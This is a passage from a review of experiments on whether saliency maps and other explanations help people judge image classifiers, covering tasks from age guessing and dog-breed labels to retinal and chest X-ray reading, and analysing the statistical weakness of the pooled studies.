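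The researchers built DeepFuse, a tool to make the search more systematic. A separate object detector names the objects in the highlighted areas and lists them by frequency. For a classifier that labels people as men or women, an engineer might mark "person" as relevant and leave neckties and bicycles unmarked. The tool then suggests which images the network classified for poor reasons. It also displays correct and incorrect classifications side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a correct classification relied on a necktie.

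The engineer can also correct the highlighted area and retrain the network to rely on the corrected area. Twelve engineers used DeepFuse over two days to improve such a classifier, and all of them produced a more accurate network than existing techniques did. This result reflects the whole tool, including the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the maps or the object names helped the engineers understand the original network.

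More recent tools also help people search across many images. *HiBug2* (2025) looks for groups of errors that share named attributes. Four practitioners used it to examine a classifier of bear species, and all preferred it to its predecessor for both insight and user experience. The researchers did not measure whether the practitioners found more faults with it. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) considers how interaction could improve explanations of computer vision models.

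Listing the objects that saliency maps highlight saves people from inspecting thousands of maps, but the list repeats the maps' errors. If a map highlights a hospital tag that the network doesn't use, the list will include the tag. The detector in DeepFuse recognises only 80 types of object, so its list would also leave out a blurred background.

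## Maps as an aid to the user's own judgement of an image

A radiologist reading an X-ray uses a saliency map to learn about the patient, whereas an engineer uses one to learn about the network. In tasks like the radiologist's, maps have usually made little difference to people's decisions. In the experiment that most clearly separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones, the effect was the opposite of what Folke and colleagues found for predicting a network's output. The maps made people more willing to accept the network's answers instead of helping them notice errors, which is useful only when the answers are right.

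### Guessing people's ages

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 online workers guess the ages of people in photographs. They chose this task because people and networks both do it moderately well and often disagree, so each can correct the other. Most groups saw a network's estimate before guessing. All the estimates came from the same network and only the maps varied, so a bad map did not come with a worse estimate.

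One group saw maps of the network that made the estimates, which mostly highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face. Another saw maps of a flawed network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
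|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and the same network's map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the flawed network's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |

The model's age estimate improved people's guesses, but no map made a significant further difference. The maps also did not significantly change trust, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the estimate. Some workers noticed the bad highlighting, and one called it "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had located the face poorly but accepted its ages because they sounded mostly right. People rated how reasonable and easy to understand the maps were, giving the real ones 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

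The averages fall in the order one would expect if good maps help and bad maps harm. The largest difference between two kinds of map was 0.7 years, but Chu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of one year. Their results for trust also leave room for a real effect, because random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the estimate than no map did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from maps than it is evidence that people ignored them.

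Two simpler additions matched the best map's average error of 8.0 years. One presented the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, and the other showed a range covering the network's three most likely ages. On photographs that people judged well and the network judged badly, seeing a single estimate could make people's guesses worse, and adding the real map did not prevent this. Among the three best-performing displays, only the range did not make guesses significantly worse on those photographs.

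Another group saw no estimates, but looked at example maps beforehand and read that the most important regions were the eyes and any lines on the face, followed by the mouth and nose. This advice reduced their error by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for the estimate. Showing a separate map for each photograph, also without estimates, had only a small and non-significant effect. People apparently benefited from learning where to look in general, and gained little from having those regions marked on every face.

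### Accepting or rejecting a label

Averages like these can hide opposite effects on right and wrong answers. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the two separately. In the study, 320 people saw photographs with the label that ResNet-34, a convolutional network, had chosen and its confidence in that label, then decided whether the label was right. This is partly a judgement about the network, but people could answer by working out what the photograph showed because they could see the label, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment with heatmaps.

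Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, and the other half judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each participant judged 30 photographs. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third very slightly to make the network fail. Before each decision, participants read a definition of the predicted category and saw three examples of it.

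People who saw only confidence scores were right about 72.44% of the ImageNet labels and 61.71% of the dog labels. Adding Grad-CAM maps made no significant difference (72.58% and 60.56%). Another group saw maps made by extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small areas that best preserve the network's score. They were right about 73.85% of the ImageNet labels but only 56.67% of the dog labels, significantly fewer than people without maps.

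The researchers also tested the three most similar training photographs from the predicted category, and a substitute map that marked the most eye-catching object. The next table gives the percentage of correct decisions for the unaltered photographs only.

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
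| Nothing | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Substitute map | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Similar photographs | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

For both image collections, both kinds of saliency map made people better at accepting correct labels and worse at rejecting wrong ones. Most of these differences are small, and each group had only 30 to 35 people, but the nine-point drop in accuracy on wrong dog labels is hard to dismiss. People with extremal perturbation maps accepted 73% of all dog labels, compared with 67% for people without maps.

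For dogs, people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones ($d'$, calculated from the percentages) was 0.47 without maps, 0.50 with Grad-CAM and 0.35 with extremal perturbation. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM raised it from 1.34 to 1.47. The maps therefore helped little, and extremal perturbation probably made people worse at judging the dog labels.

### Why a highlight supports right and wrong answers alike

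The supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* describes a photograph of an Eskimo dog that the network labelled as a malamute, a similar breed. Both kinds of saliency map highlighted the dog's face. Most people would look there to identify a dog, so the maps made the incorrect label more persuasive.

A person who reads "malamute" and sees a highlighted face will probably look for a malamute in that face. Even if the dog is an Eskimo dog, they find nearly all the features that would confirm the label, because the breeds look alike, and then have even less reason to look elsewhere. The map directs their attention equally well whether the label is right or wrong.

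The substitute maps support this explanation. They marked the dog's whole body or sometimes an irrelevant area. People who saw them rejected the most labels, catching the most errors on dogs but also turning down the most correct labels. The researchers attribute this to the maps' poor quality. People are thus more likely to reject a label when its map looks wrong and to accept it when the map looks plausible, whether or not the label is correct.

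The same account helps explain why people react differently in prediction experiments. Folke and colleagues hid which of two labels the network had chosen, so an odd highlight was a clue to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues' participants already knew the network's answer, and a highlight on the object looked like a reason for it.

Highlighting should be most useful when something is hard to find but easy to judge once found. For example, a tiny haemorrhage in a photograph of the retina may be easy for an eye doctor to recognise but also easy to overlook. Highlighting a dog's face should help less, because the face is easy to find and hard to classify.

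### Doctors reading scans

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They graded the photographs without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with both the predicted grades and an Integrated Gradients map.

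Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) describe the same study in an abstract, which counts nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. For patients with the disease, the doctors' accuracy was 47.5% without help, 56.9% with the predicted grades, and 61.5% with the grades and map, while the model alone scored 57.5%. Each of the doctors' figures has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the size of the map's contribution is uncertain. In most cases the maps added nothing to the grades. They helped when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when the disease was advanced and had features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

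The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that the assistance made doctors less accurate for patients without the disease. This may be because the map still highlights something in a healthy retina, and a doctor directed to a harmless speck may mistake it for a lesion. The comparison groups patients by whether they had the disease, not by whether the model was right, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the effect of the assistance depends on the model being right.

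Many patients in screening are healthy, so a small loss of accuracy on healthy eyes can outweigh a larger gain on diseased ones. If maps raised accuracy by 4.6 points for diseased eyes, as in the figures above, and lowered it by one point for healthy eyes, they would reduce overall accuracy wherever fewer than about 18% of patients had the disease. A clinic might still use them, because missing a dangerous case is usually worse than referring a healthy patient.

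Predicted grades can also prompt doctors to look harder, even without a map. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with vision-threatening disease that two of three unassisted doctors missed. All three doctors who saw the model's grades caught it. In another case, the model wrongly gave its highest score to "no disease" but also gave some weight to moderate disease. Two of three unassisted doctors saw no disease, while all three who saw the scores gave the correct grade. The scores showed the model's uncertainty, which people need to see when its top answer is wrong.

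### A deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether saliency maps keep clinicians from being misled by a flawed model. US regulators had called for the reasoning of medical AI to be open to review, partly so that clinicians could spot such flaws.

The trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The Hospitalist reports that they judged two cases without AI, then six with it, and a last one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a model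 the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Maps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse than without AI.

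One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so the location of the highlighting should have given them a good chance to notice the error. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

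The trial doesn't show that maps made people rely more on wrong predictions. The estimated effect of the maps was slightly positive for both models, and the predictions themselves caused the damage. Unlike in the dog experiment, the maps of the trial's biased models looked implausible to anyone who knew how to read them. Clinicians might have done worse if a wrong prediction had come with a map that highlighted the lungs.

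### Other clinical evidence

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when the researchers added SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not significant, and because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, practice may have contributed to both increases. Another of the eight collected only ratings from its 97 clinicians, who scored Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability.

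Some encouraging results come from studies in which participants received only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one such study, and it reports a benefit from explanations. If explanations make people more likely to accept whatever the model recommends, a study like this will show a benefit but can't measure the errors people would make by accepting wrong advice.

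*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of map. Its network produces a map of the evidence for disease as part of its calculation, instead of having one reconstructed afterwards. The maps highlighted clinically meaningful lesions, and clinicians who used them graded faster and more accurately. Highlighting ought to help with early retinopathy, since the signs are small and a trained reader can check each one.

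### Changing how often the model is wrong

These experiments mainly compare a model's correct answers with its wrong ones. A few researchers have instead varied the model's overall accuracy. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students watch a simulated classifier label 40 photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier made 2 mistakes for half of the students (95% accuracy) and 12 for the others (70%).

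Some students saw no highlighting. The others saw boxes that the researchers had drawn by hand, either around informative features such as ears and paws or around background and nondescript fur. The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right about 50 new photographs, without seeing its labels or any highlighting, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Students who had seen poor highlighting expected significantly fewer correct answers than those who had seen good highlighting or none, and the latter two groups did not differ significantly. The effect of highlighting was similar at both levels of accuracy, but only about ten students saw each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

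The students could tell a cat from a dog, so they knew how often the classifier had been right. Odd highlighting still lowered their expectations of its accuracy, which made their estimates worse because the simulated accuracy was unrelated to the highlighting. With a real network, some caution might be sensible, because a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass around them could fail on new photographs.

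In the age experiment, bad maps had no significant effect on trust. One difference between the studies is that Chu and colleagues asked people for their own guesses, while Nourani and colleagues asked students to rate the highlighting on every photograph and then judge the classifier. People may pay less attention to an explanation when they are making their own decision, as Buçinca and colleagues had warned.

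Chu and colleagues also gave most groups a description of the network's overall accuracy, but withheld it from two groups with bad maps. Withholding the description did not significantly change the effect of the maps.

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments on handwritten digits that varied the error rate over a much wider range, from 3% to 60%. The experiments explained each classification with similar training images instead of a map. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) describes two of these experiments in detail, with 349 participants in total. People saw a digit and the network's label and rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Half also saw three similar training digits with their labels, and the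 rest saw three unrelated digits.

The examples made wrong labels seem slightly more correct. Their average rating rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other, while ratings of right labels did not change significantly. If the network had labelled a 6 as a 0, for instance, the examples might be badly written zeros that looked like sixes, which made the mistake understandable. The ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the examples did not persuade most people that a 6 was a 0. They might mislead people more when the correct label is hard to recognise, as with dog breeds.

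The effect of the examples did not depend significantly on the error rate, but trust did. It fell sharply between error rates of 3% and 30%, then levelled off, and the examples did not restore it. People also rated wrong labels as more correct when errors were common, with averages of 1.23 at a 3% error rate and 1.99 at 60%. But 3% of 30 digits is a single error, so the lower average may reflect one badly misread digit more than people's expectations.

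Even if overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to a given map, it determines how often the map helps or harms them. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM raised correct decisions by 3.5 points for right ImageNet labels and lowered them by 1.4 points for wrong ones. If $e$ is the network's error rate, then

$$\text{net gain} = 0.035\,(1-e) - 0.014\,e$$

This is positive until the network is wrong about 71% of the time. On dogs, the limit is 55% for Grad-CAM and 30% for extremal perturbation. Maps help here only if the network is right often enough, whereas in Folke and colleagues' prediction task they helped only if it was wrong at least 14% of the time.

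The researchers estimated how accurately people would judge labels on ImageNet if easy and hard photographs appeared as often as they do in the full collection, where most labels are right. Accuracy would be 84.8% with confidence scores alone and 88.8% with Grad-CAM added. Nearly all of this gain comes from right labels in which the network was highly confident. People accepted 92.2% of these without maps and 98.0% with them. Those percentages are consistent with 8 mistaken rejections out of 103 and 2 out of 101, so a difference of about six decisions accounts for almost the whole improvement.

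For dogs, the same calculation gives 76.5% without maps and 79.8% with Grad-CAM. Automatically accepting every label in which the network had at least 50% confidence would be right 81.1% of the time.

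## What the pooled studies show

Müller's 2024 review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, including many of the experiments described so far. Most of its studies on which image features affect a model's accuracy report that saliency maps helped in at least one comparison, but often had no effect or did harm in others. Many of the studies are so small that their results would probably disagree even if the maps always had the same effect.

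Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations from the papers found. Only 14 of the 52 publications came from the systematic database search, and another 16 from the reference lists of papers already found. The database search found so few partly because abstracts often didn't mention that a paper included an experiment with people. Müller included only studies that used maps computed from real networks and measured performance, such as accuracy or speed, and left out those that only asked people how much they trusted or liked the maps. Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical analysis.

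Müller coded 70 variables for each study, including what the task required people to understand, which was recorded separately from what they were told to do. In Colin and colleagues' three experiments, for instance, the task was always to predict a network's output, but only the third, in which maps did not help, required people to understand the network's mistakes. Müller acknowledges that identifying these requirements takes judgement, and the review mentions no second coder.

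Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found benefits, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. For example, Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment counts as both a benefit and a harm, because maps helped participants when the network was wrong and hurt them when it was right. A large overall benefit and a small loss in one condition also count equally, so Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

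The review's table of studies lists baseline comparisons for 49 studies rather than 47, which would change the shares to 57%, 69% and 31%. In that table, maps brought some benefit in 21 of 32 AI-focused studies, 5 of 15 image-focused studies, and both studies that combined the two kinds of task.

### Right and wrong answers in the two kinds of task

Müller found that saliency maps usually helped in AI-focused tasks when the model was wrong, but helped in image-focused tasks only when it was right. The proposed reason is that someone judging the model needs to notice that it has done something odd, while someone judging the image needs to find the right information in it. Older research on automated aids that mark suspicious spots, in mammograms for instance, fits the image-focused result, since the marks help when the aid is right and do harm when it is wrong.

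The evidence for the AI-focused half is better. It includes Alipour and colleagues' experiment on visual question answering (VQA) and classification experiments by Folke, Yang and their colleagues. For the image-focused half, the review cites the study of diabetic retinopathy by Sayres, Taly and colleagues and four studies in which people learned from maps of correct classifications. Two of those four asked people to predict a network's output, a task the review's own table classes as AI-focused. The other two taught people to classify things such as butterflies and birds. They show that maps of correct classifications can help people learn, but they didn't test what maps do when the model is wrong.

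Nguyen and colleagues' figures provide more direct support because they compare right and wrong labels in one image-focused task, though most of the differences were small. The abstract of the 2024 version states the reversal explicitly, but the abstract of Müller's 2025 journal version reports only the broader finding that AI accuracy strongly affected the outcomes.

### A recount

One requirement coded in Müller's review is understanding which image features affect the model's performance, which is almost exactly the question of this report. Müller calls the results inconsistent. For classification, he counts in the text one study in which maps helped (Alqaraawi and colleagues) and one in which the effect depended on whether the network was right (Folke and colleagues). For visual question answering (VQA), he counts one positive result, one null result and three mixed ones.

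That tally leaves out studies to which the review's table gives the same requirement. Among them are both experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which found no effect, and the 2021 and 2022 experiments by Yang and colleagues. Another is an experiment by Sokol and Flach from 2020, in which people said which parts of an image had influenced the model. Adding every study with this requirement and a coded baseline gives 15:

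| Outcomes in the review's table | Image classification | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | Alqaraawi and colleagues; Sokol and Flach | Park and colleagues |
| Benefit and no effect | Kim, Meister and colleagues (two studies); Yang and colleagues (2022) | Alipour and colleagues; Lerman and colleagues; Ray and colleagues (2019, first study) |
| Benefit and cost | Folke and colleagues; Yang and colleagues (2021) | None |
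| No effect only | None | Chandrasekaran and colleagues (two studies); Ray and colleagues (2021) |
| Cost and no effect | None | Ray and colleagues (2019, second study) |

In the recount, the results look better for classification and worse for VQA. All seven classification studies report at least one benefit, while three of the eight VQA studies found no effect and a fourth found only harm or no effect. Park and colleagues reported the only consistently positive VQA result, but it is the least informative about maps because no group in their study saw a map without a sentence.

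Several of the other benefits are weaker than the table suggests. The two studies by Kim, Meister and colleagues and the one by Lerman and colleagues compared people with random guessing, which isn't a useful no-explanation baseline. Excluding these three studies leaves 12, eight of which report a benefit. In one of those eight, the first study by Ray and colleagues, players chose when to see explanations.

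The coding can also hide disagreement. Alqaraawi and colleagues' study is coded as showing only a benefit, but according to the table's summary of it, maps did not help people understand how features affect the network's predictions.

The 12 studies are also not all independent of each other. The experiment by Folke and colleagues and the two by Yang and colleagues come from one research group, and the four VQA studies by Alipour, Ray and their colleagues have two authors in common. That leaves six separate teams, which is too few to establish that VQA differs from classification.

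### How far chance could produce mixed results

In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, about 32 people saw saliency maps and 32 did not. Maps raised the average score by 5.6 percentage points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10.9 points, so the effect was $d = 5.6/10.9 = 0.51$ standard deviations. The 95% interval for the gain runs from almost zero to about 11 points.

Piper, Grittner and colleagues (2019), in *Exact replication*, explain how to work out the chance that a repeat of such an experiment will be significant. The first step is to divide the effect by the noise in its measurement. With $n$ people in each group, this gives

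$$d\sqrt{n/2} = 0.51 \times \sqrt{32/2} = 2.04.$$

A result is significant at the usual level when the measured value exceeds about 1.96. In repeated experiments, the measured value would scatter around 2.04 with a standard deviation of 1, so it would exceed 1.96 only about 53% of the time. Piper and colleagues compared this to tossing a coin, and tossed one instead of repeating their own experiment on mice.

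For an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected value has to be 2.8, which is the threshold of 1.96 plus another 0.84. The required group size is then

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.51}\right)^2 \approx 60.$$

So a repeat would need about 120 people instead of 64, and more if the first experiment overestimated the effect. Effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates, because the same experiment would have missed the threshold with worse luck. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) estimated the size of this problem from more than 40,000 medical trials. A trial with a p-value of 0.05 had only a 29% chance of reaching significance again in an exact repeat, and a repeat with 80% power would need over 16 times as many people. The original effect had a 93% chance of being in the right direction. Nobody has made the same estimate for experiments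 on saliency maps, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more repeatable than medical trials.

If five teams repeated the 2020 experiment exactly, each with a 50% chance of a significant result, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five found a benefit and the same chance that none did. In the other 94% of cases, a reviewer would find "mixed results" and might look for nonexistent differences between the teams' networks, maps or participants. If the true effect were half as large, at 0.25 standard deviations, each team would have only a 17% chance of finding it.

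Chance is a less plausible explanation for findings of harm. An experiment of this size would find significant harm about once in 30,000 attempts if maps helped by half a standard deviation, and 2.5% of the time if they had no effect. Most of these studies make many comparisons, which raises the risk. With six independent comparisons and no true effect, the chance of finding at least one significant harm is 14%. But Shen and Huang found significant harm twice, the second time with new photographs, which is unlikely to be luck.

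### Shortcomings that many of the studies share

The choice of photographs is another source of chance error, and adding participants doesn't reduce it. In Yang, Folke and Shafto's 2022 experiment, the effect of maps varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 17 points, or roughly 14 after allowing for the limited number of people who judged each one. If the effect varies as much in other tasks, an experiment with 14 photographs, like Alqaraawi and colleagues', would have a standard error of $14/\sqrt{14}$, or 3.7 points, from the photographs alone, which is large compared with a gain of 5.6 points. Their test compared participants and treated the 14 photographs as fixed, so the p-value of 0.045 doesn't account for the chance that other photographs of cats and horses would have given a different result.

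Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, even counting those that only stated in words whether a difference was significant. For the rest, readers can't tell a real difference from noise. About one study in six gave no information about its participants.

The studies also often used weak comparisons. Müller identifies four publications that compared people who had maps with random guessing, which is a very low standard. In each publication, people with maps did not beat guessing in at least one condition.

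About half of the publications mainly presented a new technique and added an experiment with people. This probably biases comparisons against ordinary saliency maps, which did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended map or another kind of explanation. As Müller points out, researchers often design such studies to bring out the strengths of their own method.

### Why counting studies is not a meta-analysis

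Müller's review counts the studies in which saliency maps helped, hurt or had no effect. It uses these counts as an overview and relies mainly on a discussion of individual results. The counts are easy to misread as an estimate of how well maps work. Unlike a meta-analysis, the review doesn't estimate the size of the effect by averaging the studies' results and giving more weight to the precise ones.

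In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical treatments, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) describe counting studies by statistical significance as "unacceptable". A small study and a large one can measure the same effect, but only the large one may reach significance and be counted as showing a benefit. Adding more studies doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

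If 12 studies each had 32 people per group and the true effect were 0.25 standard deviations, each study would have a 17% chance of finding a significant effect. On average, two would count as benefits and ten as null results, and most readers would conclude that maps don't work. A meta-analysis of the same studies would have about a 93% chance of detecting the effect. But the studies in the recount differ too much in their tasks and measures for a simple average, and some don't report the information needed for a meta-analysis.

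McKenzie and Brennan accept a cruder method that counts only the direction of each effect and ignores significance. For the model's errors, the direction can be determined in six of the 12 studies, if one includes the reconstructed figures for Alqaraawi and colleagues. In all six, people who saw maps or other explanations predicted errors better than people who saw none. If maps made no difference, the chance of six results in the same direction would be 1 in 32. For the model's correct answers, the direction is clear in five studies, and people with maps predicted them worse in four.

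This pattern is the most consistent in the 12 studies, but it comes from only three research teams. If each team counts once, the probability that all three would agree on errors by chance rises to 1 in 4. One of the six differences, in the 2021 study by Ray and colleagues, is only 0.3 percentage points. People may also predict more errors only because they doubt the model more.

### Meta-analyses of explanations in general

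Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). In these studies, which covered images, text and tables, people made their own decisions with an AI's help. An AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of AI support without explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's answers.

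If scores vary as much as they did in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point. By the formula above, an experiment would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Nearly all experiments in this field are far smaller, so we should expect null results from them even if explanations help slightly.

The small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

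In Haag's analysis, about half of the variation between studies in the added benefit would be expected from random differences between samples. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, that share rose to about 85%, and the average effect hardly changed. Most studies of explanations in general are therefore compatible with one small effect, and a few exceptions account for much of the apparent inconsistency.

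Haag and Müller agree that explanations usually add little to an AI's answer when people make their own decisions. An earlier meta-analysis, published in 2022, pooled nine articles and found a similarly small effect that was not significant. Haag and Müller also agree that the kind of explanation matters less than its designers might hope. Müller found that the choice of saliency method had surprisingly little influence. In Haag's analysis, the added benefit was 0.11 for methods that mark important features (including saliency maps), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The benefit of marking important features did not differ significantly from the other two.

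Haag's meta-analysis excluded studies in which people predicted what a model would do, so it can't confirm Müller's findings about AI-focused tasks. It also couldn't test whether explanations work differently for more accurate models, because most studies didn't report the information needed. Its average combines decisions where the AI was right with those where it was wrong, so a gain on one and a loss on the other could average out to nearly zero.

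Although the average effect is small, it could still be larger in particular tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, one of the two tasks Guo and colleagues analysed. For images, Müller expected maps to be most useful when the hard part is finding something, but excluded the studies of such tasks because they didn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the AI.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in work published ten months after Müller's search. Factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Both groups did better with explainable AI than with an AI that gave no explanation, and the factory workers' median error rate fell to about a fifth.
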